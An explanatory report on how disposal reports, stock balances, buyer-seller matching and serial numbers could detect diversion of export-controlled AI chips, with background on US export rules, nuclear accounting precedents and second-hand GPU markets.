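# Reporting the sale and disposal of AI computing hardware to detect diversion of export-controlled chips

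## AI chips, export controls and what diversion means

An AI chip is a processor built for large artificial-intelligence workloads, such as training a language model or running one for millions of users. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first developed GPUs to render computer graphics, and AI researchers began using them to train neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known models, including the H100. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) uses the term "AI chip" only for high-end chips of the grade that data centers buy, which excludes the graphics cards in home computers.

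An AI chip does little on its own, so manufacturers build it into an AI server, which commonly holds eight AI chips along with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Some units are larger, such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 chips in a single rack. Data centers join thousands of chips into a cluster that works as one system.

US rules measure all this hardware by total processing performance (TPP). The basic step of neural-network arithmetic is a multiplication followed by an addition. A chip's TPP is twice the peak number of these steps it can perform, in trillions per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives an H100 a TPP of 15,832, so an eight-chip server comes to 126,656. The 72-chip rack comes to about 2,592,000, as much as 164 H100s. "One unit" in an inventory may therefore refer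 to very different amounts of processing performance, and losing a rack means losing about 20 times as much as losing a server.

### Why governments control the chips

The American case for control is mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs and enforces export controls on civilian goods with military uses, set out its reasons again in its latest chip rule, of November 2026. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) the feared uses of advanced AI include the development of weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, cyberattacks and disinformation. (The rule writes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where most people write "AI", following an executive order. The hardware is the same.)

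Chips are easier to control than software or data because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy a trained model or an algorithm at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why chips are practical to govern. Large clusters are detectable because they draw a great deal of power. Suppliers can exclude a buyer by refusing to deliver. Officials can count chips and add up their performance. Finally, only a handful of companies control key steps in making chips.

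The power to exclude matters most for export controls and is also the most fragile of the four. It works at the moment of sale, but after that it depends on somebody knowing who has the chip, and a server is small enough to move easily on a pallet. Sastry and colleagues list diversion and evasion among the things that could defeat such controls.

The controls have changed almost every year. BIS issued the first on 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023) and reinforced them in October 2023 to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips or to make chips BIS considered critical for military advantage. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added to the rules on goods made abroad with American technology. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide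 licensing system for advanced chips, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its licensing policy for some chips bound for China. The rule of 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, restricted remote use of chips by Chinese companies, and required licenses for five more countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

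### From the designer to the data center

Some customers buy AI chips directly from Nvidia, and others buy finished servers from a builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. Chips can also take a longer route through distributors, which are wholesalers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names only a few major distributors: TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. Distributors rarely deal with the final customer. They supply resellers, which are smaller and more numerous firms around the world.

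An H100 may be sold several times before it reaches a data center. Nvidia designs the chip, and a foundry (a contract chip factory) makes it. Nvidia sells it to a server builder, which puts it into a server with seven others and sells the server to a distributor. The distributor sells the server to a reseller, which sells it to a company that runs a data center. Each firm knows its own buyer, but what it learns about later buyers depends on what that buyer chooses to share.

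The builder may well have a statement naming the data center as the final customer. But that statement came up the supply chain from a firm that wanted the sale to go through, and Avellar and Grunewald warn that companies can forge documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures. Exporters must also file shipment details electronically with the government before goods leave the United States, but these filings record what left the country and don't show what a given site holds today.

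The original seller usually knows first-hand only which distributor bought a chip, not where it was eventually installed. Chips are attractive to govern because design and manufacturing are concentrated in a few companies, but that concentration has largely disappeared by the time resellers take over. Avellar and Grunewald consider it infeasible to follow every chip's full paper trail. They would check a random sample, mainly to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not themselves selling to prohibited customers.

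The chain of holders can also grow after the data center switches the server on. The owner can sell the server, return it, give it to an affiliate or scrap it, and each of these adds another holder whom the first seller may never have heard of. A report of sales and disposals would fill this gap, because the party giving up the hardware is the only one certain to have dealt with the recipient.

### Exports, reexports, transfers and diversion

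The legal vocabulary comes from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers and which cover goods made in the United States and many made elsewhere. BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country) of U.S.-origin items* (2015) explains that a foreign-made product can fall under the EAR if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content, or if it is the direct product of certain American technology and is going to specified destinations. The second test is important for AI chips because a foundry abroad may have made the chip. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the November 2026 rule kept the version of this test for advanced computing hardware, including its worldwide scope.

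The table follows an invented server from California to Southeast Asia.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Shipment out of the United States | A builder in California ships the server to a distributor in Singapore. |
| Reexport | Shipment from one foreign country to another | The distributor ships it to a reseller in Malaysia. |
| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | A data center company in Kuala Lumpur buys the server, runs it for two years, then sells it to a bank across town. |
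| End user | The party that will use the item | The data center company, while it runs the server. |
| Ultimate consignee | The party abroad that finally receives the item | The data center company's purchasing subsidiary, which takes delivery on its behalf. |
| Diversion | Movement of a controlled item to a place, user or use that export law does not authorize | The reseller writes the data center company's name on the papers and ships the server to Shenzhen without a license. |

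Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), goods that merely pass through Singapore on their way to China count as an export to China. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer by the change of user or use, so the goods do not have to move. In January 2026 a European company paid $1.5 million to settle a case involving such a transfer. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes how the company's subsidiary in China had passed chipmaking items to a Chinese foundry on the Entity List, BIS's list of parties to whom special license requirements apply.

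The end user and the ultimate consignee are often the same company, and people diverting chips often give a false name for the ultimate consignee. In the case of ALX Solutions, a California company, US prosecutors allege that the defendants listed freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia as ultimate consignees. A forwarder arranges transport and has no use for an AI server, so it would ordinarily be listed as an intermediate consignee.

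Whether a sale needs a license depends on where the buyer's parent company is headquartered as well as where the buyer is located. Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. Since 17 November 2023, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), exporters of advanced computing hardware have needed a license to supply any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in one of these countries or Macau, wherever the company itself operates. A reseller in Singapore can therefore divert a server by selling it without a license to the local subsidiary of a Beijing firm. A record that gives only the recipient's country would not reveal this diversion, because the server never goes to China.

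### Diversion, remote use and licensed sale

Public debate about Chinese access to American chips often conflates three different things. This report is about one of them, physical diversion, in which the hardware itself goes to someone who is not legally allowed to have it.

Remote use leaves the hardware where it is. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a chip lawfully installed in an overseas data center, whose computing power a customer in a restricted country rents over the internet. For years this looked lawful. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

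Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips in these years, far out of proportion to their economies. National Law Review attributes much of the excess to data centers built to rent computing power to Chinese customers, but says some of the chips probably did go on to China. Import totals are therefore not a measure of smuggling, because they do not distinguish chips that stayed in those data centers from chips that were sent on. A record of who holds the chips could at least help to tell them apart.

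The November 2026 rule requires a license for large-scale remote supply to companies from the restricted countries, and BIS (2026) presented it as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. The rule has made the legal line harder to draw. If a data center starts serving such customers above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, even though the hardware stays where it is. BIS also maintains that some earlier arrangements were already unlawful, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Because no hardware changes hands, a report of sales and disposals would have nothing to record. Finding prohibited remote use requires records of customers and workloads.

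A chip can also go to a restricted country legally, under a license. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. An H200 in a Chinese data center is therefore no longer proof of wrongdoing, and an investigator has to check whether a license covers that chip and that user. The chip remains controlled after a licensed sale, so it is still diversion if the buyer later passes it to an unauthorized user.

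### Who answers for a resale

If the Malaysian reseller in the table ships the server to Shenzhen, it breaks American law, even though it is a foreign company and may never have dealt with an American one. According to BIS, a US-origin item stays subject to the EAR "regardless of how many times it is reexported, transferred, or sold", and whoever makes the next transfer is responsible for having a license. BIS can impose civil penalties on a foreign reseller on its own authority and cut the firm off from American exports. Criminal punishment takes longer because the Department of Justice has to indict the people involved and get them extradited.

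The builder and Nvidia, by contrast, are not liable for what a distributor or reseller does later unless they had "knowledge" that the buyer planned to divert the goods. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller who had good reason to suspect this plan cannot defend itself by saying that nobody confirmed it.

BIS's guidance also requires exporters to inquire whenever a transaction shows "red flags", and it forbids what it calls self-blinding, which means deliberately avoiding information that would raise a doubt. The ALX case provides examples of red flags. The company was founded 20 days after BIS began to require licenses for the chips in question. According to the complaint, its listed customers had no apparent history of using such hardware and no infrastructure to run it, and the money came from firms that the paperwork did not list as recipients.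 Morrison Foerster reports that in May 2025 BIS also recommended checking whether a site has enough power, cooling and floor space for the equipment it has ordered.

None of this obliges a seller to track the goods after a sale that raised no doubts. A builder that screened its distributor properly and saw nothing odd can lawfully not know where the server is a year later. This is defensible, since it would be harsh to punish a manufacturer for the lies of a buyer three sales away. But it gives the firms with the best records and the most to lose only a limited legal reason to look past their own customer. For data centers, the November 2026 rule strengthens that reason by treating a refusal to provide enough information about customers as a red flag that presumptively gives the seller knowledge.

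A duty to report disposals would instead apply to every sale by a covered owner, so it would not depend on anyone noticing a warning sign. But as under present law, chips would be difficult to trace once a foreign company owned them. Avellar and Grunewald observe that tracing them means getting access to the company's records and perhaps inspecting its premises, which may be impractical without a formal agreement with the government of the country concerned.

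## What a sale or disposal report contains and how it is used to find missing chips

A disposal report records the hardware that an owner has sold or otherwise given up. Each entry covers one transaction and lists the items, quantity, date, method and recipient. The table shows an entry for an invented sale of 50 servers, each holding eight H100s.

| Field | Example entry | What an investigator can learn |
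|---|---|---|
| Item and serial numbers | Eight-chip H100 server; 50 server numbers and 400 chip numbers | Exactly which hardware left, and whether a chip found elsewhere came from this owner |
| Quantity | 50 servers, 400 chips | How far the owner's stock should have fallen |
| Date | Sold 3 March, left the site 9 March | Which count should already show the drop, and which export rules applied |
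| Method | Sale | Whether the chips still exist, and whose stock they should have joined |
| Recipient | A reseller in Malaysia, with its registration number and its ultimate parent's headquarters | Whom to ask next, and whether the sale needed a license |
| Destination | A warehouse in Johor, for resale | Where to look |
| Supporting evidence | Invoice, export license, carrier's receipt, signed delivery note | Whether anyone besides the owner confirms the entry |

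A report gives the quantity in both servers and chips because a "unit" can be a server or a much larger rack. It gives separate dates for the sale and the departure because hardware is often sold on one day and moved on another. It lists the recipient and the destination separately because a buyer can have goods delivered to a warehouse or a freight forwarder.

Supporting evidence matters because everything else in the entry is the owner's own claim. Documents are most useful when someone else wrote them for another purpose. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives an example from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Syria's atomic energy authority bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006, and Syria told the IAEA that hospitals needed it to shield radiotherapy rooms. The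 shipping papers gave the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA noted the contradiction in a report concluding that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

An owner who is diverting chips will lie on the form, but Baker argues that compulsory self-reports are still worth having because detail makes a lie easier to disprove. If Russia reported only a national total of its intercontinental missiles, another government would need to know about many of its bases to show that the total was false, whereas inspecting a single base might be enough if Russia reported a figure for each one. Similarly, an owner's claim to have sold 1,200 chips last year is hard to refute, but if the owner has to name each buyer, with dates and serial numbers, one named buyer who has never heard of the deal can expose the lie.

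### Why the method and the date matter

Every disposal reduces the number of chips in the owner's records, but the method determines where the chips should appear next. If the owner sold them, donated them or passed them to an affiliate, they must appear in the recipient's stock. If the owner returned them, the maker should have them. Destroyed chips should not reappear anywhere.

An owner can easily claim falsely that a chip was destroyed, because there is no later holder to contradict the claim. Baker lists falsely reporting that chips were melted down as one way to divert them, and suggests two remedies. Inspectors could watch the destruction, or the rules could require owners to store retired chips until they are obsolete, so that a chip diverted later would be worth little.

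*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter rule. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization that wants to halt work toward AI smarter than humans. The draft counts a broken or surplus chip as a working one until an international body certifies its destruction, and it bans salvaging or reselling the chip's parts without permission, because somebody might repair a "dead" chip and run it in secret. This would be a nuisance for an ordinary data center, which would have to keep failed hardware in its inventory records until the certificate arrived. But the same concern applies to much milder schemes. A useful form distinguishes chips that were shredded from chips sent to a recycler who tests and resells whatever still works, since "scrapped"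 can describe both.

Recent transactions deserve the most attention because the chips are easier to find. Soon after a sale, the first recipient may still have the hardware or remember who took it, and the carrier's records and warehouse footage are more likely to exist. Each later resale makes the search longer. Early recovery is also more useful, because after four years a server has lost value to newer models and somebody has already used it for all that time.

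The more often owners report, the more recent the information will be. With annual reports, a chip's departure in January might not be reported until the following January. Scher and colleagues propose that governments update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before any planned transfer, so that inspectors can watch the chips leave. These requirements suit a treaty in which an international body approves every transfer, but they would be a lot to ask of a company that sells a few used servers at short notice. For such a company, a report shortly after the sale would preserve most of the benefit for tracing.

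Records of older sales can still show who should have had which chips when reporting began. The same draft calls for collecting several years of these records from chipmakers, server builders and distributors and comparing them with what owners declare.

### The stock balance

The central calculation is the one a shopkeeper does at stocktaking:

Expected stock = opening stock + acquisitions − sales − other disposals

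Unexplained difference = expected stock − physical count

Suppose a data center company reports the following for one year.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 10,000 |
| Bought | + 4,000 |
| Sold | − 1,200 |
| Scrapped | − 300 |
| Returned to the maker | − 45 |
| **Expected stock** | **12,455** |
| Physical count | 12,155 |
| **Unexplained** | **300** |

The missing 300 chips would be a serious loss if they are H100s, even though they are only about 2.4 percent of the expected stock and could be mistaken for careless record-keeping. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in mid-2025, so 300 would have cost more than $9 million. Their draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 H100s or the equivalent, and 300 is almost 19 times that threshold.

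Without the disposal figures, an official who knows only the opening stock and the purchases would expect 14,000 chips, find 12,155 and be 1,845 short. Of those 1,845, 1,545 left lawfully and 300 did not, but the official could not tell this from the figures. A second company that sold 1,500 chips instead of 1,200, and lost none, would show the same shortfall, so the official would have to investigate both companies or neither.

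Someone who has only the two stock figures can see that the company grew from 10,000 chips to 12,155 in a year, but not that any chips are missing. A few hundred missing chips are easiest to overlook at companies that are expanding fast.

The formula has two weaknesses. The first is that it takes the opening stock as given. Chips that disappeared before the first count are never included, so a company could divert chips one day and start with a clean record the next. This omission may be large. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already moved between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and such a wide range suggests that existing records are poor. The makers' old sales records help because they show how many chips the company should have had at the start.

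The other weakness is that the owner supplies most of the numbers. If the company above had diverted the 300 chips, it could hide this by reporting 1,500 sales instead of 1,200. The expected stock would fall to 12,155, which would match the count. Reporting 600 chips scrapped instead of 300 would have the same effect. A balance that closes is therefore reliable only if the sale and scrap entries are accurate, and somebody has to check those entries against a source that the owner does not control.

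### Matching sellers with buyers

For a sale, that source is the buyer. Each transfer between two reporting companies should appear twice, once as a disposal in the seller's report and once as an acquisition in the buyer's. The company in the example reported selling 1,200 chips. If its buyers' reports add up to only 900, another 300 chips need explaining.

These 300 chips are separate from the 300 missing from the stock count, which the company's own records placed in its building. The seller reported that this second group had left the building, but the buyers reported that it never arrived. That makes 600 chips to account for.

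The second group may also never have left the seller. If the company sold only 900 chips and invented the rest of the sale, its expected stock should have been 12,755, and a count of 12,155 means 600 chips are missing from its own building. The total is the same as if 300 chips had been lost or taken on the way to a buyer, or a buyer had failed to record them. But here the suspect is the seller, which would have invented the sale of those 300 chips to cover part of its own shortage.

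The remaining fields help to decide between them. An investigator would start by checking the recipients of the sales that have no counterpart. If there is a carrier's receipt and a signed delivery note, the investigator would next contact the buyer, who may have resold the chips without recording the sale. If the receipt shows delivery to a freight forwarder, the forwarder should know where the goods went next. If the seller has an invoice but no evidence of shipment, suspicion returns to the seller. A seller that invents a sale must also invent a buyer or find a real one willing to lie. A company that reports receiving chips it never got will have to explain why they are missing at its next count.

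Matching requires both parties to report. If an American company sells to a foreign reseller with no duty to report, there is no second report to check the seller's against. Scher and colleagues address this by having the sending and receiving governments both coordinate with the international body on the route, custody and receipt of each shipment. This works only if the receiving countries cooperate.

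Small buyers are a second gap, because under the draft treaty a holding of up to 16 H100s stays off the register. If a seller split 300 chips among 30 buyers, ten each, investigators would have no buyer's register to compare with the seller's records. Under the draft, governments should make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when somebody gathers small lots into a large cluster. But its ranking of methods for finding chips within a country rates sales records as very useful only for clusters of 1,000 H100s or more. For clusters of 100 or 16, it rates them as somewhat useful and not to be relied on. Collecting sellers' reports on small lots too would help, because they would show repeated sales of ten chips to related companies at one address.

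### What serial numbers add

Totals can match, by accident or by design, even when chips are missing. Suppose the company diverts 300 new chips and fills the empty slots with 300 older ones, bought for cash from a seller who reports nothing. The count would still be correct, but comparing serial numbers would show that 300 listed chips are missing and 300 unlisted ones are in their place.

The same check can reveal missing chips that a total conceals. In the worked example, the count was 300 short. Suppose that inspectors read every serial number and find 12,115 chips that are on the list and 40 that aren't. The total is still 12,155, but 340 listed chips are missing, because the 40 unlisted chips hid part of the loss. The unlisted chips are also of interest, since another owner may be looking for them.

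Governments have long used serial numbers in nuclear arms control, including under several missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the IAEA uses them for assemblies of nuclear fuel rods. Baker explains that they are meant to make substitution difficult, since someone who removes an item will often put something similar in its place. For the same reason, a chip report needs the serial numbers of the individual chips as well as the servers. Someone could take the eight chips out of a server and leave the server in its rack with its label intact.

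Serial numbers also let investigators search for specific missing chips. A customs officer can do little with a report that 300 chips are missing, but can compare a list of their serial numbers with a seized shipment, a repair request or a batch offered for sale. If one of the chips is found in Shenzhen, an investigator can use the records to identify the last company that reported having it, then check whether that company reported a sale, and to whom. Sastry and colleagues describe a central registry that would keep this chain of custody for every chip, but investigators can also compare separate reports if the reports use the same serial numbers.

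Serial numbers can be unreliable because the labels they are printed on can be moved or copied. Matching lists of serial numbers catches diversion when the diverter was careless, but someone has to inspect the hardware to find the other cases.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The nearest precedent for this reporting is nuclear material accounting. States that have promised not to build nuclear weapons must declare how much nuclear material they hold and where. They require facility operators to keep accounts, which IAEA inspectors check on site. An unexplained difference between the accounts and the material present is called "material unaccounted for".

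According to Baker, much of the inspectors' work is simple. They look, count, measure, and tip cans to judge their weight. To detect subtler cheating, such as replacing an item with a dummy or taking a little material from each of many cans, they use radiation detectors and test samples in a laboratory.

The results at declared sites have been good. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia both planned to. Baker drew on a wide range of sources, but a diversion that nobody noticed would not appear in them. The serious failures happened at sites that states had not declared. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency learned of secret facilities mainly from intelligence services. Chip accounts would very likely miss undeclared sites too. A stock balance can show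 that 300 chips have left a declared data center, but finding the undeclared one where they are now running would take other information.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because they are discrete objects that can be counted. Uranium in powder or liquid form has to be weighed and sampled, and every measurement has some error, so a small discrepancy may not mean that any material is missing. A shortfall of 300 chips may have an innocent explanation, but it can't be the result of that kind of measurement error.

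Chip accounts could also begin with nearly complete production figures from a handful of firms. Standard nuclear safeguards agreements, by contrast, do not extend the accounts to uranium mines and mills, so the IAEA cannot simply add up everything a country has mined. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that each type of dual-use nuclear equipment under international supply controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Sastry and colleagues think it would be very hard to build a factory for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the leading edge.

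The comparison with nuclear accounting is weaker after that first sale, because chips are merchandise and most transfers are ordinary business. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and governments back the accounts. Chip accounts would have to track goods through every distributor and reseller.

The numbers are also much larger. Belfield estimates that a data center for the largest training run possible in 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents if past growth continued. At a site with ten million chips, a clerical error rate of one in a thousand would leave 10,000 chips with incorrect records.

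Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are harder to detect at ports and borders than nuclear material because they give off no radiation, which many nuclear inspection methods rely on to confirm what a container holds. A customs officer with a suspicious container of computer parts has to open it and know what to look for, so the paperwork, particularly the list of serial numbers, is more important for chips than for nuclear material.

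### Innocent differences and false alarms

Most differences between the records and the chips actually on hand will probably have ordinary causes. If the seller ships 400 chips on 30 March and the buyer unpacks them on 4 April, neither company's inventory for 31 March may include them. One company may enter 50 servers where the other enters 400 chips. If someone types the letter O for a zero in a serial number, one chip appears to be missing and an unknown one appears in the records. An inventory of a building may include chips that belong to a tenant or a leasing company, while an inventory of the building owner's assets does not. Staff may also forget to count spares stored in a cupboard.

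Some innocent errors have the opposite effect, making a shortage look smaller or producing a surplus. These are worse because they can hide a real loss. In the worked example, the company returned 45 chips to the maker. If the maker sent 45 replacements and nobody recorded them as acquisitions, the expected stock should have been 12,500 and the real shortage is 345. A surplus therefore deserves as much attention as a shortfall.

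False alarms would be a serious problem if diversion is rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 500 companies report and five of them are diverting chips. If the check catches all five but also flags 10 percent of the honest companies, officials have about 55 cases, of which roughly one in eleven is real, and about 50 honest companies have to defend their bookkeeping. If each alarm led to a raid or a freeze on deliveries, companies would quickly stop cooperating. The first response to a difference should take little effort, such as a second count or a request for the delivery note.

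In practice, officials would have to ignore small differences to reduce the number of alarms, but these allowances add up across sites. Baker makes this point about treaty verification, where the tolerance for each part of the system has to be lower than the tolerance for the whole. If officials ignored any difference under 50 chips per site, smugglers who knew the limit could take 49 from each of 200 sites, almost 10,000 chips in total, without triggering an inquiry.

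An allowance for timing can also be abused, because a warehouse could always claim that the chips an inspector asks to see left yesterday. Baker suggests requiring facilities to hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, as the IAEA does in a similar procedure. Even a few days' delay would cost an AI chip distributor money, since its business depends on moving stock quickly, so the rule would be easier to defend for large stores of idle chips than for every reseller.

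Comparing serial numbers across later reports will resolve many of the remaining discrepancies. Chips that were in transit at the end of March appear in the buyer's next report under the serial numbers the seller gave. A mistyped number usually differs from a missing one by a single character. A diverted chip produces neither kind of match, so its number stays on the list of missing numbers quarter after quarter. This works only if the list is carried over from one report to the next. If the company in the example started its new year with the 12,155 chips it counted, its next report would balance and the 300 missing chips would drop out of the records. Its opening stock should instead be 12,455, with 300 chips marked as missing until someone finds them or explains where they went.

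## How used AI chips leave their owners

Data centers regularly replace AI chips that still work, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains that a site that cannot get more power can earn several times as much from each kilowatt by replacing its old chips with new ones. A company with cheaper electricity may want the old chips.

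### How long owners keep AI chips

Estimates of an AI chip's lifespan range from one year to ten, partly because some measure how long the chip physically lasts and others how long its first owner keeps it. For tracing, the first owner's holding period matters more. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) puts this period at about three years in commercial data centers, roughly the length of a warranty. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, uses its GPUs intensively for five to six years and then moves them to lighter jobs for several more.

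The companies with the most chips say they last a long time. The blogger Sean Goedecke cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired a server containing A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020, before the H100. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, as saying in November 2025 that GPUs shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization. Neither company is neutral, because Amazon rents out old chips and Nvidia wants customers to think its products last. The evidence for very short lives is even weaker. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that heavily used chips last one to three years, but it came from a supposed Alphabet engineer whose name the site could not verify.

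Company accounts don't show when chips leave their owners. A depreciation schedule only spreads the cost of a purchase over time, and a company can keep using a chip for years after writing it down to nothing, or sell it long before then. If staff also delete written-off equipment from the inventory, the chip can leave the building without changing any record. The useful lives that companies assume are also disputed. Before ChatGPT, cloud companies typically assumed that chips and servers would last about six years, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Michael Burry thinks such assumptions are now far too generous and estimates that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while the research firm Alpine Macro considers the fear overstated.

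How long owners keep their chips determines when large numbers will reach the second-hand market. Cao and colleagues note that Nvidia shipped more than 3 million GPUs to data centers in 2023. Most of those will come up for resale in 2026 if owners keep them for three years, or in 2029 if they keep them for six.

### Second-hand prices and volumes

The table combines March 2026 second-hand prices from Cao and colleagues with September 2026 figures from Silicon Data, a company that sells price data. The Russian technology site iXBT published the Silicon Data figures in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026).

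| Chip | Second-hand price, March 2026 | Share of launch price, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| V100 16GB (2018) | $60 | not given |
| A100 40GB (2020) | $1,900 | 25% (A100, version not given) |
| A100 80GB | $5,800 | as above |
| H100 (2022) | $18,500 | more than 50% |
| B200 | not given (about $75,000 new) | 158% |

Silicon Data has an interest in a healthy resale market because its founder, Carmen Li, also runs Compute Exchange, which opened a marketplace for used GPUs in July 2026. Silicon Data's H100 price of $18,500 nevertheless agrees with the research. Cao and colleagues put a new H100 at about $32,000 in 2024, so the price has fallen about 42 percent. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, had warned of a much larger loss, 85 to 90 percent of a chip's market value within three to four years, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily.

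Cao and colleagues also fitted a curve to the prices they collected:

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

Here P₀ is the launch price, t is the chip's age in months, and τ and β set how soon and how sharply the price falls. For the A100 40GB, the fitted values are τ = 61.7 and β = 4.66. A β above 1 means that the price falls slowly at first and then faster. On this curve, the chip would sell for about $850 in September 2026, or 7 percent of its launch price. Silicon Data put A100s at 25 percent that month, although its figure may be for the more expensive 80GB version. The curve fits past prices well but seems unsafe for forecasting, because a shortage of new chips can keep the price of old ones high. iXBT adds that Nvidia has almost stopped selling accelerators separately and now mostly sells complete servers that cost millions of dollars, so smaller buyers have to turn to the used market.

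Volumes are much less certain than prices. In its launch announcement, Compute Exchange (2026) claimed to have seen requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, mainly H100s and A100s. These figures come from a broker and describe requests, not completed sales. Shipments from three years ago are no better a guide, because some of the largest owners may have kept nearly all the chips they bought.

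### The routes and their paperwork

An owner can give up a chip in at least ten ways. For each, the table shows who holds the chip afterwards, what paperwork the parties normally produce, and where an investigator is likely to lose track of the chip.

| Route | Holder afterwards | Usual paperwork | Where the trail can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct resale | The buyer | Contract, invoice, delivery note | The invoice lists servers but no chip numbers |
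| Sale through a broker or refurbisher | The broker, then its customers | Purchase order, test report | The broker splits or mixes lots |
| Trade-in | The maker or dealer | Credit note for a new order | The owner books a discount and no disposal |
| End of a lease | The leasing company, or the user if it buys | Return and inspection record | The leasing company resells chips it never listed individually |
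| Seizure by a lender or sale in insolvency | The lender or a buyer at auction | Loan agreement, liquidator's sale record | Nobody left at the company knows the equipment |
| Transfer to an affiliate | A company in the same group | Internal transfer form | The group treats it as no transfer at all |
| Warranty return | The maker or its repair contractor | Return authorization | The replacement has a different serial number |
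| Donation | A university, school or charity | Gift letter, receipt | The recipient later sells it as surplus |
| Recycling | The recycler, then buyers of parts | Collection note, often by weight | The recycler resells working parts |
| Destruction | Nobody | Certificate of destruction | The certificate is vague or false |

Direct resale is the easiest route to follow because the owner deals with the buyer, but the goods can still go missing in transit. According to NDTV Profit's *Is Nvidia RTX 5090 Scalping Bubble Bursting?*, two pallets of Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards, worth about $470,000, went missing from an airport in Brazil in October 2026. Only the buyer's report would reveal such a loss.

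Brokers make tracing harder because they sell in lots to whoever pays. In 2026 the reseller Core 4 Solutions listed a 300-rack cluster with 9,600 A100s on eBay for $59.7 million. Measured by TPP, those chips equal about 3,000 H100s. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* valued the A100s alone at roughly $24 million, or $2,500 each. Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay* later reported that the listing had closed, with no sale confirmed. An outsider cannot tell whether Core 4 sold the cluster privately, broke it up or still has it. The listing also offered local pickup, and if a buyer collected the racks, no carrier would have a record of where they went. Reports from the previous owner and from Core 4 would answer most of these questions.

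Refurbishers separate chips from the servers they were sold in. Cao and colleagues built a 128-chip cluster entirely from used parts, including V100s, processors, memory and motherboards. They stress-tested the GPUs and removed those unsuitable for the work. When a commercial refurbisher works this way, the label on the outside of a server no longer shows where its chips came from, so a seller's report that lists only server numbers is of little use after the first rebuild.

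In a trade-in, the dealer takes the owner's old hardware and reduces the price of the new. If the owner's accountants record only a cheaper purchase, the old chips remain on the books after they have left, and the next stock count finds fewer chips than the books list, for an innocent reason.

### Leases, loans and affiliates

When a data center leases chips, the leasing company owns them. At the end of the lease, the data center may send the chips back or buy them and keep them in their racks. A reporting form would have to cover both shipments and changes of ownership, because the return involves no change of ownership and the purchase involves no shipment. The leasing company is also a weak source of information about the hardware if the builder delivered it straight to the data center and nobody from the leasing company read the serial numbers.

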